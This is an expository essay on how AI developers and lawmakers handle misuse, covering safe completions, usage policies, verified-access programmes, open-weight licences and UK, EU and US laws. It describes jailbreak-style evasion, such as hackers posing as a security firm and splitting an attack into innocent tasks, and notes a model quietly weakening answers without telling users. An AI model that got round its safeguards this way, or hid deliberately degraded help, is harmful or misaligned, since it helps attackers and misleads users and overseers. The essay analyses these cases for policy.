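If a model can't tell users apart, its developer has to set one limit on detail for all of them. A virologist developing a vaccine then receives the same general explanation as a stranger with no laboratory, although she could safely use much more detail. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to supply new forbidden material even for research that seems legitimate.

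A limited exception covers material that users provide themselves. A model may translate or summarise a document containing restricted information, because the user already has it and doing so adds little risk. The model may not fill in missing steps or correct dangerous instructions. The exception therefore helps an expert who needs a paper translated, but not one who needs to work out why an experiment failed.

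How much withholding details hinders experts depends on what they can find elsewhere. A licensed fireworks technician can use a manufacturer's data sheet to look up the figures that GPT-5 withheld, and loses only a few minutes. A bomb-maker can probably find the data sheet too, so withholding the figures may do little good.

The stakes are higher for practical laboratory skills that few people write down. OpenAI suspects that lacking such knowledge, including the ability to work out why an experiment failed, is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a biological threat, so it tests whether its models can troubleshoot laboratory work. The same help would be valuable to a graduate student whose cell cultures keep dying, which means a strict limit on detail protects the public most in the areas where it also hinders honest scientists most.

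A developer can reduce this conflict by giving verified experts access to a less restricted model. But the developer then has to check who they are and what they do, and judging only the answer was supposed to avoid such checks.

### Harm built up from permitted answers

A person can also do harm by combining answers that each seem harmless and that the policy allows. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) examines this problem. The coding tutor's lessons are another example, since a reviewer could have approved each one.

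The reward in safe-completion training does not address this well, because the grading models score one final response at a time, along with the conversation that led to it. The score can reflect what the user said earlier in that conversation, but not what he asked last week, from another account or of another company's model. OpenAI covers part of the problem by testing its models against simulated attackers who adapt and escalate their requests during a conversation.

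Stricter limits on single answers would mostly burden honest users, so the developer would do better to monitor users' conversations for suspicious patterns. No change to the model's training can replace that monitoring.

This gap could also affect how a company judges its own performance. If its main measure is the share of answers that break the policy, a crime committed with the help of permitted answers does not count as a failure, so OpenAI could report an excellent score for a model that had helped somebody carry out an attack. The suits over the two mass shootings raise a similar problem, because the plaintiffs complain about months of conversations as well as individual answers.

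### The people around the model

A broader criticism is that companies expect too much of the model's judgment. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that developers install a kind of conscience in a model and then treat the whole system as safe. The model's judgment comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its principles and chose the thresholds for testing it. When the model fails, explanations tend to leave these people out, and the company responds by adjusting the model.

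Singhal writes mainly about companies' safety frameworks and descriptions of a model that "goes rogue", but part of the argument applies directly to misuse. A model has only the information that reaches it in a conversation. It can't independently determine what a user intends beyond what he types, why another business has built a product on it, or what other software will do with its answer.

Singhal calls a system safe if the remaining risk is one that society is willing to tolerate, and secure if it stays within limits that its owner has set. By this definition, safe completions are a security measure, because OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful facilitation, trains the model to comply and measures whether it does. A perfect score would show that the model follows OpenAI's policy, but not that the policy allows the right amount of detail about pathogens. The outside reviewers' ratings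 partly address this because the reviewers used their own judgment, but they rated individual answers, not the risk to the public.

Relying on one model also risks concentrating mistakes. In most institutions, several people consider an important decision, and one can catch another's error. A badly written clause in a model's policy affects every conversation at once, unless another safeguard catches the result. However, the company can also correct a hosted model for everyone at once, which is much faster than retraining thousands of employees.

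Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have replied to Singhal directly, but OpenAI's documents contain most of a reply. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as only one part of its safety strategy, alongside rules for users, testing and monitoring. It accepts that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. Some violations, such as spam and fraud, depend on what people do with an answer, so OpenAI handles them mainly outside the model. It also runs separate classifiers, which are programs that look for dangerous requests and answers.

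Singhal anticipates this objection and accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary and that companies have added others around it, but still objects that the developer chooses which risks to consider and decides when its own precautions are good enough. Adding more safeguards does not solve this problem if the same company designs and evaluates all of them. Singhal proposes that independent auditors examine how companies choose data and train models, and that incident reports record who made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did.

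The criticism is most convincing when it concerns who sets the limits. It is weaker as an objection to training models to judge their answers, because other safeguards would have to prevent more misuse if the model gave everybody full instructions. Singhal makes no claim about how effective the current measures are, and the results for GPT-5 suggest that this kind of training reduces harmful answers. The training cannot identify a user who asks only permitted questions, or stop a user from returning after a refusal. A company needs rules about its users, and a way to enforce them, to address those problems.

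## Usage policies, account bans and verified access

Every customer of a hosted AI model agrees to a usage policy, which sets rules on how they may use the model. The policy lets the company close a customer's account or ask for proof of identity before unlocking a risky ability, whereas training a model to give safe completions changes only its answers.

### Banned content and banned purposes

Revised policies from OpenAI and Anthropic took effect in November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) is mainly a short list of forbidden activities. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much longer. It took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the policy. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) mostly describes forbidden content.

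| Company | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing, obtaining or using weapons of any kind | Damaging or breaking into someone else's system | Case by case, for a particular partner, use and set of conditions |
| Anthropic | Designing, making or testing weapons; making a germ or chemical deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat | Finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's authorisation | Verification programmes for security and life-science work; tailored contracts with some governments |
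| Google | No separate clause, but a ban on content that facilitates terrorism, violence or illegal acts | Content that facilitates phishing, malware or disruption of services | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or a public benefit that outweighs the harm |

Google's wording is close to an output-level standard. A hospital security officer who requests a fake phishing email to train nurses seems to break the rule, unless Google treats her request as educational. According to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company added its exceptions without changing its enforcement, which suggests that its reviewers were already making them.

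Anthropic's cyber clause is a use-level rule. A customer may search a bank's network for weaknesses only if the bank has agreed. This targets the actual wrong much better than a ban on a kind of content would. But Claude sees only what the customer types, and an attacker can falsely claim that the bank has agreed. The clause on germs and chemicals has no such condition. It forbids everyone to use Claude to make a pathogen more contagious, even a vaccine laboratory with good reasons.

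OpenAI has changed how it polices use. Its policy's changelog shows that in 2021 it set detailed requirements for each type of application and banned some types, such as tweet generators. Developers had to register their applications and wait for approval. OpenAI stopped making them wait for approval in October 2022, dropped registration two weeks later, and relied on monitoring instead. Soon afterwards it released ChatGPT, and it could hardly have approved each use in advance from then on. Its 2026 access schemes bring back advance approval for a few dangerous abilities.

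### From an automated flag to a ban

Companies use software for the first check because no company could employ enough people to read every conversation. Suppose that 10 of a million users are planning an attack, and that a detector catches all 10 but also flags one in a thousand honest users. It will flag about 1,010 people, and if the company closed all their accounts, about 99% of the closures would affect honest users.

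Under Anthropic's policy, a blocked request does not by itself indicate a violation. Google combines automated detection with human review, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, and notifies users once it has confirmed a violation. If a user repeats the violation, Google may restrict their use of its AI products or their whole Google account, which for many people includes their email. Anthropic can warn users or slow, limit, suspend or close their accounts. Google and OpenAI both offer an appeal.

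A case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 went through most of these steps. In September its staff noticed suspicious activity and traced it to hackers who they concluded were working for the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few. They told the model that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Over ten days Anthropic closed the accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded. Banning a user after the fact is a reasonable response to theft, but it would do little good after someone had released a pathogen.

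OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, and Anthropic promises similar reports to the authorities. OpenAI's usage policies contain no equivalent promise about a planned killing. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it revokes access when it detects that somebody may be planning violence. A banned user can still carry out the plan, or come back, as the Tumbler Ridge killer did when she opened a second ChatGPT account. Anthropic forbids banned users to return under another account, but it can enforce this only if it can identify them.

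### OpenAI's identity checks for security work

OpenAI began checking the identities of some security specialists in February 2026, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer who wants to repair the flaws or from an attacker who wants to exploit them. Since the request does not reveal which, OpenAI wants to base access on the user's identity, behaviour and other signs of trustworthiness, according to SecurityBrief US.

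Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals could use an automated identity check, while organisations had a limited partnership arrangement. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* notes that the check on individuals includes a government identity document.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives an example of how verifying a user changes what the model will do. A user asks for code that exploits a published software flaw, which defenders need to confirm that a repair works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for outdated versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the code. When the defender asks to try it on a live website, the model declines again, and only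 GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists, prepares the test. Nothing in the printed request proves that the user has permission to attack that website, so OpenAI was relying on what it had already learned about the account holder.

In August OpenAI added two tiers to the programme, which it now calls Daybreak (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026)). Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking repairs, and individuals can apply for it. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and is normally open only to organisations. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen security in general. Members may use the tools only internally and may not pass them on to their customers.

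OpenAI has tightened the conditions as its models have improved. At the start of September it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Blue members now meet fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards for anyone without Red approval. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI concedes that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

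### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which was available to everyone with strict safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5, which was available to a small group with some safeguards removed. Anthropic was cautious because of what the model could do. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write attack code for a known Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

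Classifiers check requests to Fable. If a request seems to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or to be an attempt to copy the model's abilities through distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The user is told when this happens. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch.

The company deliberately rerouted most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. It had tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Without special training, they did better than models built to analyse proteins. Gene therapists need to make such predictions, and so would somebody designing a dangerous virus. Routing by topic doesn't distinguish between these uses, so a cancer researcher also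 gets the weaker model.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of security organisations and infrastructure providers it works with in collaboration with the US government. It planned to give selected biologists similar access, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still in place. Other organisations had no systematic way to apply.

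Fable also gave worse help with some AI research without telling users, which made many researchers furious, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic quickly agreed to notify users in these cases as well. The complaint was fair, because people who don't know an answer was deliberately weakened can't object or look for help elsewhere.

After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards, the government issued an export order in June, which led Anthropic to add a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding more often. The public may have gained little in return, since weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws.

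By October, Anthropic had replaced hand-picking users for security work with an application process. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, all of which include recent versions of Mythos.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | Photo identification or business registration, and a description of the work |
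| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and development of attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also accreditation or proof of an established testing team, and background checks on staff |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also proof of authority to test such systems, in a review with the US government |

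This is a large expansion, because a freelance researcher with a passport and a paid account can now apply for the lowest tier. Anthropic aims to reply within two days. But no tier allows extortion, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose.

### Cryptographic findings kept secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Identity checks did not solve this problem, because the researchers were doing their jobs and the risk was that anybody who obtained their results might be able to misuse them.

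In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say that they promptly told the US government about the findings and restricted access to them. They do not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including those that only their staff use, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

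The companies were judging the output by how much damage it could do. In July, Anthropic had made the opposite decision about two other attacks it had found with Claude, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both in detail because neither affected any system in use.

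Secrecy harms defenders unusually little in this case, because they can avoid the weaknesses without understanding them by switching to the government's newer standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. If a model discovered a way to make a virus more contagious, there would be no replacement for the human immune system. Secrecy would still be right, but it would leave vaccine developers with less to work on. Secrecy is also temporary protection at best, since, as the companies acknowledge, laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too.

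### Privacy, exclusion and borrowed identities

A company that judges its users has to collect information about them. With the June release, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including that of business customers. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time an employee views it and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. A hospital or law firm may still find this hard to accept, but stored records can reveal an attack spread over many requests, which a check on single answers would miss. OpenAI faces the same conflict. According to Help Net Security, it may limit its more permissive models for customers whose data it does not keep, or who reach the models through another company's platform, because it cannot see who these customers are or what they are doing.

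The checks also exclude some honest people. Individuals normally cannot get the higher tiers at either company, although independent researchers find many serious flaws. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. A foreign operator that wants the top tier must satisfy the American government as well as Anthropic. OpenAI's programme is not available in every region, and individual members need a paid plan and a physical security key.

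Applicants have little recourse if a company makes a mistake. When OpenAI rejects somebody after an identity check, its support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted removing access from some Blue members after a fault in its own verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Losing access for even a few days could be serious for a security team responding to an attack.

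Criminals can try to use someone else's approval. A physical key stops a thief who has only a password, and Anthropic's limits on the number of users make it harder to share access widely. Neither measure stops an approved employee from taking a bribe. A headline on the technology site VKTR refers to a report that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch. Verification is still worth having because it makes misuse harder and gives investigators a name to start with. It works best against people who want to avoid being caught, so it is less effective against an attacker who expects to die.

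### Open-weight licences

None of these measures works on a model that somebody has downloaded, because the developer has no account to close and usually doesn't know who has a copy.

Developers can attach conditions to a model's weights through a licence. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid uses such as making weapons and malicious code, while DeepSeek released its R1 model under a standard licence that allows almost anything. A licence gives the developer a right to sue, which may deter a company with assets and a reputation but is unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing. It also doesn't physically prevent anyone from running the model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on a Llama model. Meta replied that this violated its terms, but it could not take the model back.

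Open-weight models also reduce the value of restrictions on hosted ones. When OpenAI launched its identity checks, it expected other developers to offer models with strong cyber abilities soon, some with open weights. Once that happens, a criminal who would fail the check can download an open-weight model instead. The checks therefore matter most for abilities that no open-weight model yet has.

Customers can use a hosted model's answers to help train a substitute for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to train competing models this way without permission. OpenAI's stated reason is that such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. The rule also protects both companies from competition, so they would probably want it even if the safety argument were weak.

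A use-level standard is hard to apply to open-weight developers because they lose control of a model once they release it. If the law holds a developer responsible only for misuse it knew about, the developer will almost never be liable, because it cannot learn what a particular user is planning. If foreseeable misuse is enough, the developer can foresee on the day of release that somebody will ignore the licence, but it can do nothing about it afterwards. As with the open-weight version of the coding tutor, a court could usefully judge only the developer's choices before release, under a design-level standard.

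Other companies could take over some of the monitoring. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people run them on rented servers. The firms that rent out those servers could check identities and close accounts, much as OpenAI does. These firms would miss a state or wealthy group with its own machines, and anyone whose model is small enough to run on a laptop.

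## Laws written for AI systems

A company can rewrite its usage policy at any time, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can ignore it. Legislators have started to write rules for AI that developers cannot waive. The most specific rules cover tools that make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

### From banned images to banned tools

These images are harmful in themselves. A fake nude picture of a teacher humiliates her no matter who requested it, and hardly anyone outside law enforcement has a legitimate reason to generate sexual images of children. A ban therefore takes very little away from honest users, who would have lost a great deal if the coding tutor's lessons had been banned.

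British law first dealt with the people who use the tools. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, a person commits an offence by intentionally requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without her consent and without reasonably believing that she consents. A companion offence covers creating the image, and neither offence is aimed at the company that supplies the tool.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds offences for people who make and supply the tools. One makes it a crime in England and Wales, punishable by up to five years in prison, to "make or adapt a thing" for creating sexual abuse images of children, or to possess or supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so it should cover model weights. As of July 2026 the government had not brought this offence into force. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual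 abuse material factsheet* describes a separate defence for authorised testing. Without that defence, a developer could hardly check whether its safeguards worked.

This offence depends on the tool's purpose. Someone who retrains an open-weight image generator on abuse pictures has adapted it for creating more of them, but the company that published the original generator has not, even if it could foresee that somebody would do this.

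The offence for intimate images has been in force since 29 June 2026 and is broader. A company commits it, whatever its private intentions, by making or supplying a tool that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think was for generating fake intimate images. The company has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people using the tool on someone who had not consented. The maximum sentence is three years, and a director who consented to the offence can also go to prison.

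The Home Office and Ministry of Justice describe this as strict liability in their *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026). Prosecutors must prove that the company made or supplied the tool and that a reasonable person would see its purpose. The company must then prove what precautions it took, because it knows what they were. The people suing OpenAI over the two mass shootings must instead prove that the company was careless, even though OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

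The ministers responsible, Hanson and Levitt (2026), say in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offence covers all generators of intimate images, whether or not the people shown have consented. An app that reliably checked for consent would still fall within the offence, but its maker would have a strong defence.

### The European ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a similar ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, with effect from 2 December 2026. It sets out two situations in which a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) may not market a system that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent.

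A provider breaks the law if making such images is the system's intended purpose. A provider whose system was built for something else also breaks the law if the system's design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get them without significantly modifying the system, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The ban as adopted goes well beyond tools whose primary purpose is to undress people, and a general-purpose image editor with poor filters can violate it. Some early accounts describe only the primary-purpose tools, including The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*, written when negotiators reached their agreement.

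The regulation's introductory notes list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse by users. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The notes also say that the ban should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical ability. The standard for safeguards applies to the tool's design, although regulators identify a bad design by looking at the tool's outputs.

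A business that uses such a system breaks the law only if it does so to make the forbidden images. The AI Act does not count people acting for personal, non-professional reasons as "deployers", so a teenager who uses one to undress a classmate in a photograph seems to fall under national criminal law. The fine for breaking the ban is up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

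### Applying the bans to Grok

Grok is a general-purpose chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Around the start of 2026, X's users found that it would undress people in photographs. They generated thousands of nude images, some of minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

X first held its users responsible, warning in a statement reported in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that it would treat anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content like someone who had uploaded it. This response targets individual uses, so it is weak when a single tool lets thousands of strangers do the same thing in a few days. X later blocked Grok from undressing real people, a change that applied to all users at once.

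Neither the British offence for intimate images nor the EU ban was in force at the time. The table shows how each law would probably have applied if it had been.

| Law | Test for the maker | Would Grok have failed it in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, images of children | Did someone make or adapt the tool for this purpose? | Probably not |
| UK, intimate images | Would a reasonable person think the tool was for this, and did the maker take all reasonable steps? | Arguable |
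| EU | Was the output intended, or foreseeable and reproducible without adequate safeguards? | Almost certainly, for pictures that exposed intimate parts |

The British test for intimate images is hard to apply to Grok because most people would say that a chatbot is for answering questions. A prosecutor could argue that the image editor is itself a "service" and that the jury should consider it alone, much as the authors suing NVIDIA singled out a few scripts in a large toolkit. She could add that, after weeks of news reports, a reasonable person might say that a company which left the feature unchanged was supplying it for undressing people. If the jury agreed, xAI would struggle to establish the defence, since other companies' image tools already blocked such requests.

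The EU's test fits the Grok case much better, because people repeatedly obtained the images with ordinary requests. But the EU's ban does not cover partly nude pictures that leave intimate parts hidden, and many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis. British law defines an intimate image more broadly, and Mills & Reeve thought that many of the Grok images would qualify.

British authorities had to use older powers. In January, Ofcom, which regulates online services, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act of X, the network that carried the pictures. X could be fined 10% of its worldwide revenue. According to the law firm JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*, Ofcom could not investigate xAI, the company that had built the generator. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case in October. The new act also requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal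 content, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

Enforcement of the EU ban may be uneven. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in November that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it. Such gaps should matter less for Grok than for small apps. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the EU's AI Office has exclusive power over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and over those embedded in the largest online platforms.

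Open-weight image generators will be harder to judge. A person who retrains a model to produce forbidden images has surely made a significant technical modification, so the original provider is not responsible. Deleting one line of code to switch off a filter probably doesn't count as a significant modification. The European Commission is consulting on guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), and the guidelines would be a good place to specify which modifications are significant.

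Legislators could use the EU's wording for other dangerous outputs, such as instructions for making a pathogen, but it would be harder to enforce. An inspector can type a request into an image generator and see within a minute whether it produces a prohibited image. She would need specialists, and possibly an experiment too dangerous to perform, to tell whether a laboratory procedure would work. A few failures would also matter more for pathogens. A filter that stops 99% of requests for fake nudes prevents nearly all of the harm, but if 1% of requests for a working pathogen get through, they could still lead to an attack.

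### California's SB 53

Laws on the most advanced models require developers to study those dangers in advance. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the abandoned diffusion rule. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

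These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it decides whether to release a model. The company must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

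- giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The clause on weapons plainly covers misuse, but the clause on cyberattacks excludes much of it. That clause applies to attacks without human oversight, and a criminal who directs a model through each step is overseeing it. The Chinese hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 are a borderline case, since people picked the targets and Claude carried out most of the attack. A developer that took the wording literally could leave human-directed attacks on hospitals or power grids out of its framework.

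The act also excludes risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model. This exclusion applies to a model's outputs and limits which uplift, or added help in causing harm, counts as a catastrophic risk. For example, a company need not treat its chatbot's ability to repeat a chemistry textbook as a catastrophic risk, because a poisoner could get the same information from the book.

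The exclusion is narrower than the export exemption for published information in one useful way. A developer cannot claim that its model is harmless because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Otherwise each company could point to the others, and no model would count as adding anything. Like the export exemption, the exclusion shouldn't cover a new procedure that a model pieces together for a user.

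SB 53 sets a design-level standard that each company largely writes for itself. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. A company that promises little and does what it promised has probably complied. The act gives victims no new right to sue. A published framework may still help them in a negligence case, because a company that skipped a test it had called necessary will have trouble explaining why.

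### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The ban would have applied even if the developer had followed its own safety plan.

That bill would also have made a developer liable for a criminal's conduct only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented it. This combined a use-level test with a design-level one, and it would have given the coding tutor's maker a fairly good defence, because a single pupil's theft is possible but hardly probable.

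Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's. The amended version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but it adds an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The change makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. It also removed the only provision in either law that would have let a state declare a model too dangerous to release. Developers had objected, with some reason, that nobody could predict what a court would consider unreasonable. New York could have answered that objection by having an agency issue standards, but it chose not to.

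### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The definition does not specify whether deliberate crime counts. Product-safety rules have traditionally dealt more with carelessness, such as a worker reaching into a running machine. The new ban on image-abuse tools suggests a broader reading, because providers are expected to foresee people who deliberately get around their filters.

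The Act uses the term mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control access to public services. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse. Cuatrecasas notes that the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 55 of the Act covers the models most likely to help with weapons. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and "assess and mitigate" systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

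Article 55 largely covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" without using the phrase. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable effects on public health and safety, and its introductory notes mention models that lower the barriers to developing weapons. A provider therefore cannot ignore a user who wants to make nerve gas just because its terms forbid that use.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
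|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Presumption above 10^25 operations |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

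The European duty is the strongest of the three because it requires companies to "mitigate" risks. A company that measured a danger accurately, published the result and did nothing about it might comply with California's law, but it would violate Article 55. The fines differ even more. A developer with $50 billion in turnover could owe the EU $1.5 billion, whereas a $1 million fine would be too small to affect its decisions.

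Article 55 does not specify how much risk a provider may accept. Under a 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, signatories set their own acceptable risk levels and justify them. Every signatory must study certain risks, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the duty under Article 55 still applies to both companies.

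The EU does not exempt open-weight models from Article 55, although it excuses smaller ones from some paperwork. Providers of open-weight models have to do most of their mitigation before release. Specialised tools such as Evo 2 still fall below the compute threshold. Evo 2 was trained with about a fifth of the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk, and it may not count as a general-purpose model.

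### The new Product Liability Directive

Article 55 does not provide compensation for victims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025. Injured people will instead rely mainly on national negligence law and the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026 to products placed on the market after that date.

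The directive expressly defines software as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, which settles a question American courts are still arguing about. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes death, injury or some kinds of property damage, even if it took reasonable care. Victims cannot recover purely financial losses under the directive, so the owner of the crypto wallet would probably get nothing.

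A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges are supposed to ask what the public at large, including bystanders, may expect. This standard avoids the main weakness of the American consumer-expectations test.

Judges must also consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use". Under the directive's introductory notes, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by a distracted machine operator or a child. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a massacre resembles neither, and a court could hold that manufacturers need not design for such a person. But it could also hold that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to refuse, particularly when its maker has advertised that it does. If the product is defective, the killer's part in the crime does not reduce what the manufacturer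 owes the victims.

The notes also say that information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that the newspaper was not a defective product under the older directive. An AI company could argue that its chatbot's recipe for a poison is also only information. The better answer is probably that the software is defective because it failed to refuse, much as an American judge distinguished an app's defects from its expression in *Garcia*. No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

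Victims should find it easier to prove their claims than before. A victim who shows that her claim is plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. If a case is so technical that her claim is excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

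These rules matter most when a company holds the chat logs and test results. They help much less with open-weight models, because the victim first has to show whose product it was. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. That protects a volunteer or a university group, but it is less certain that it protects a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its other services.

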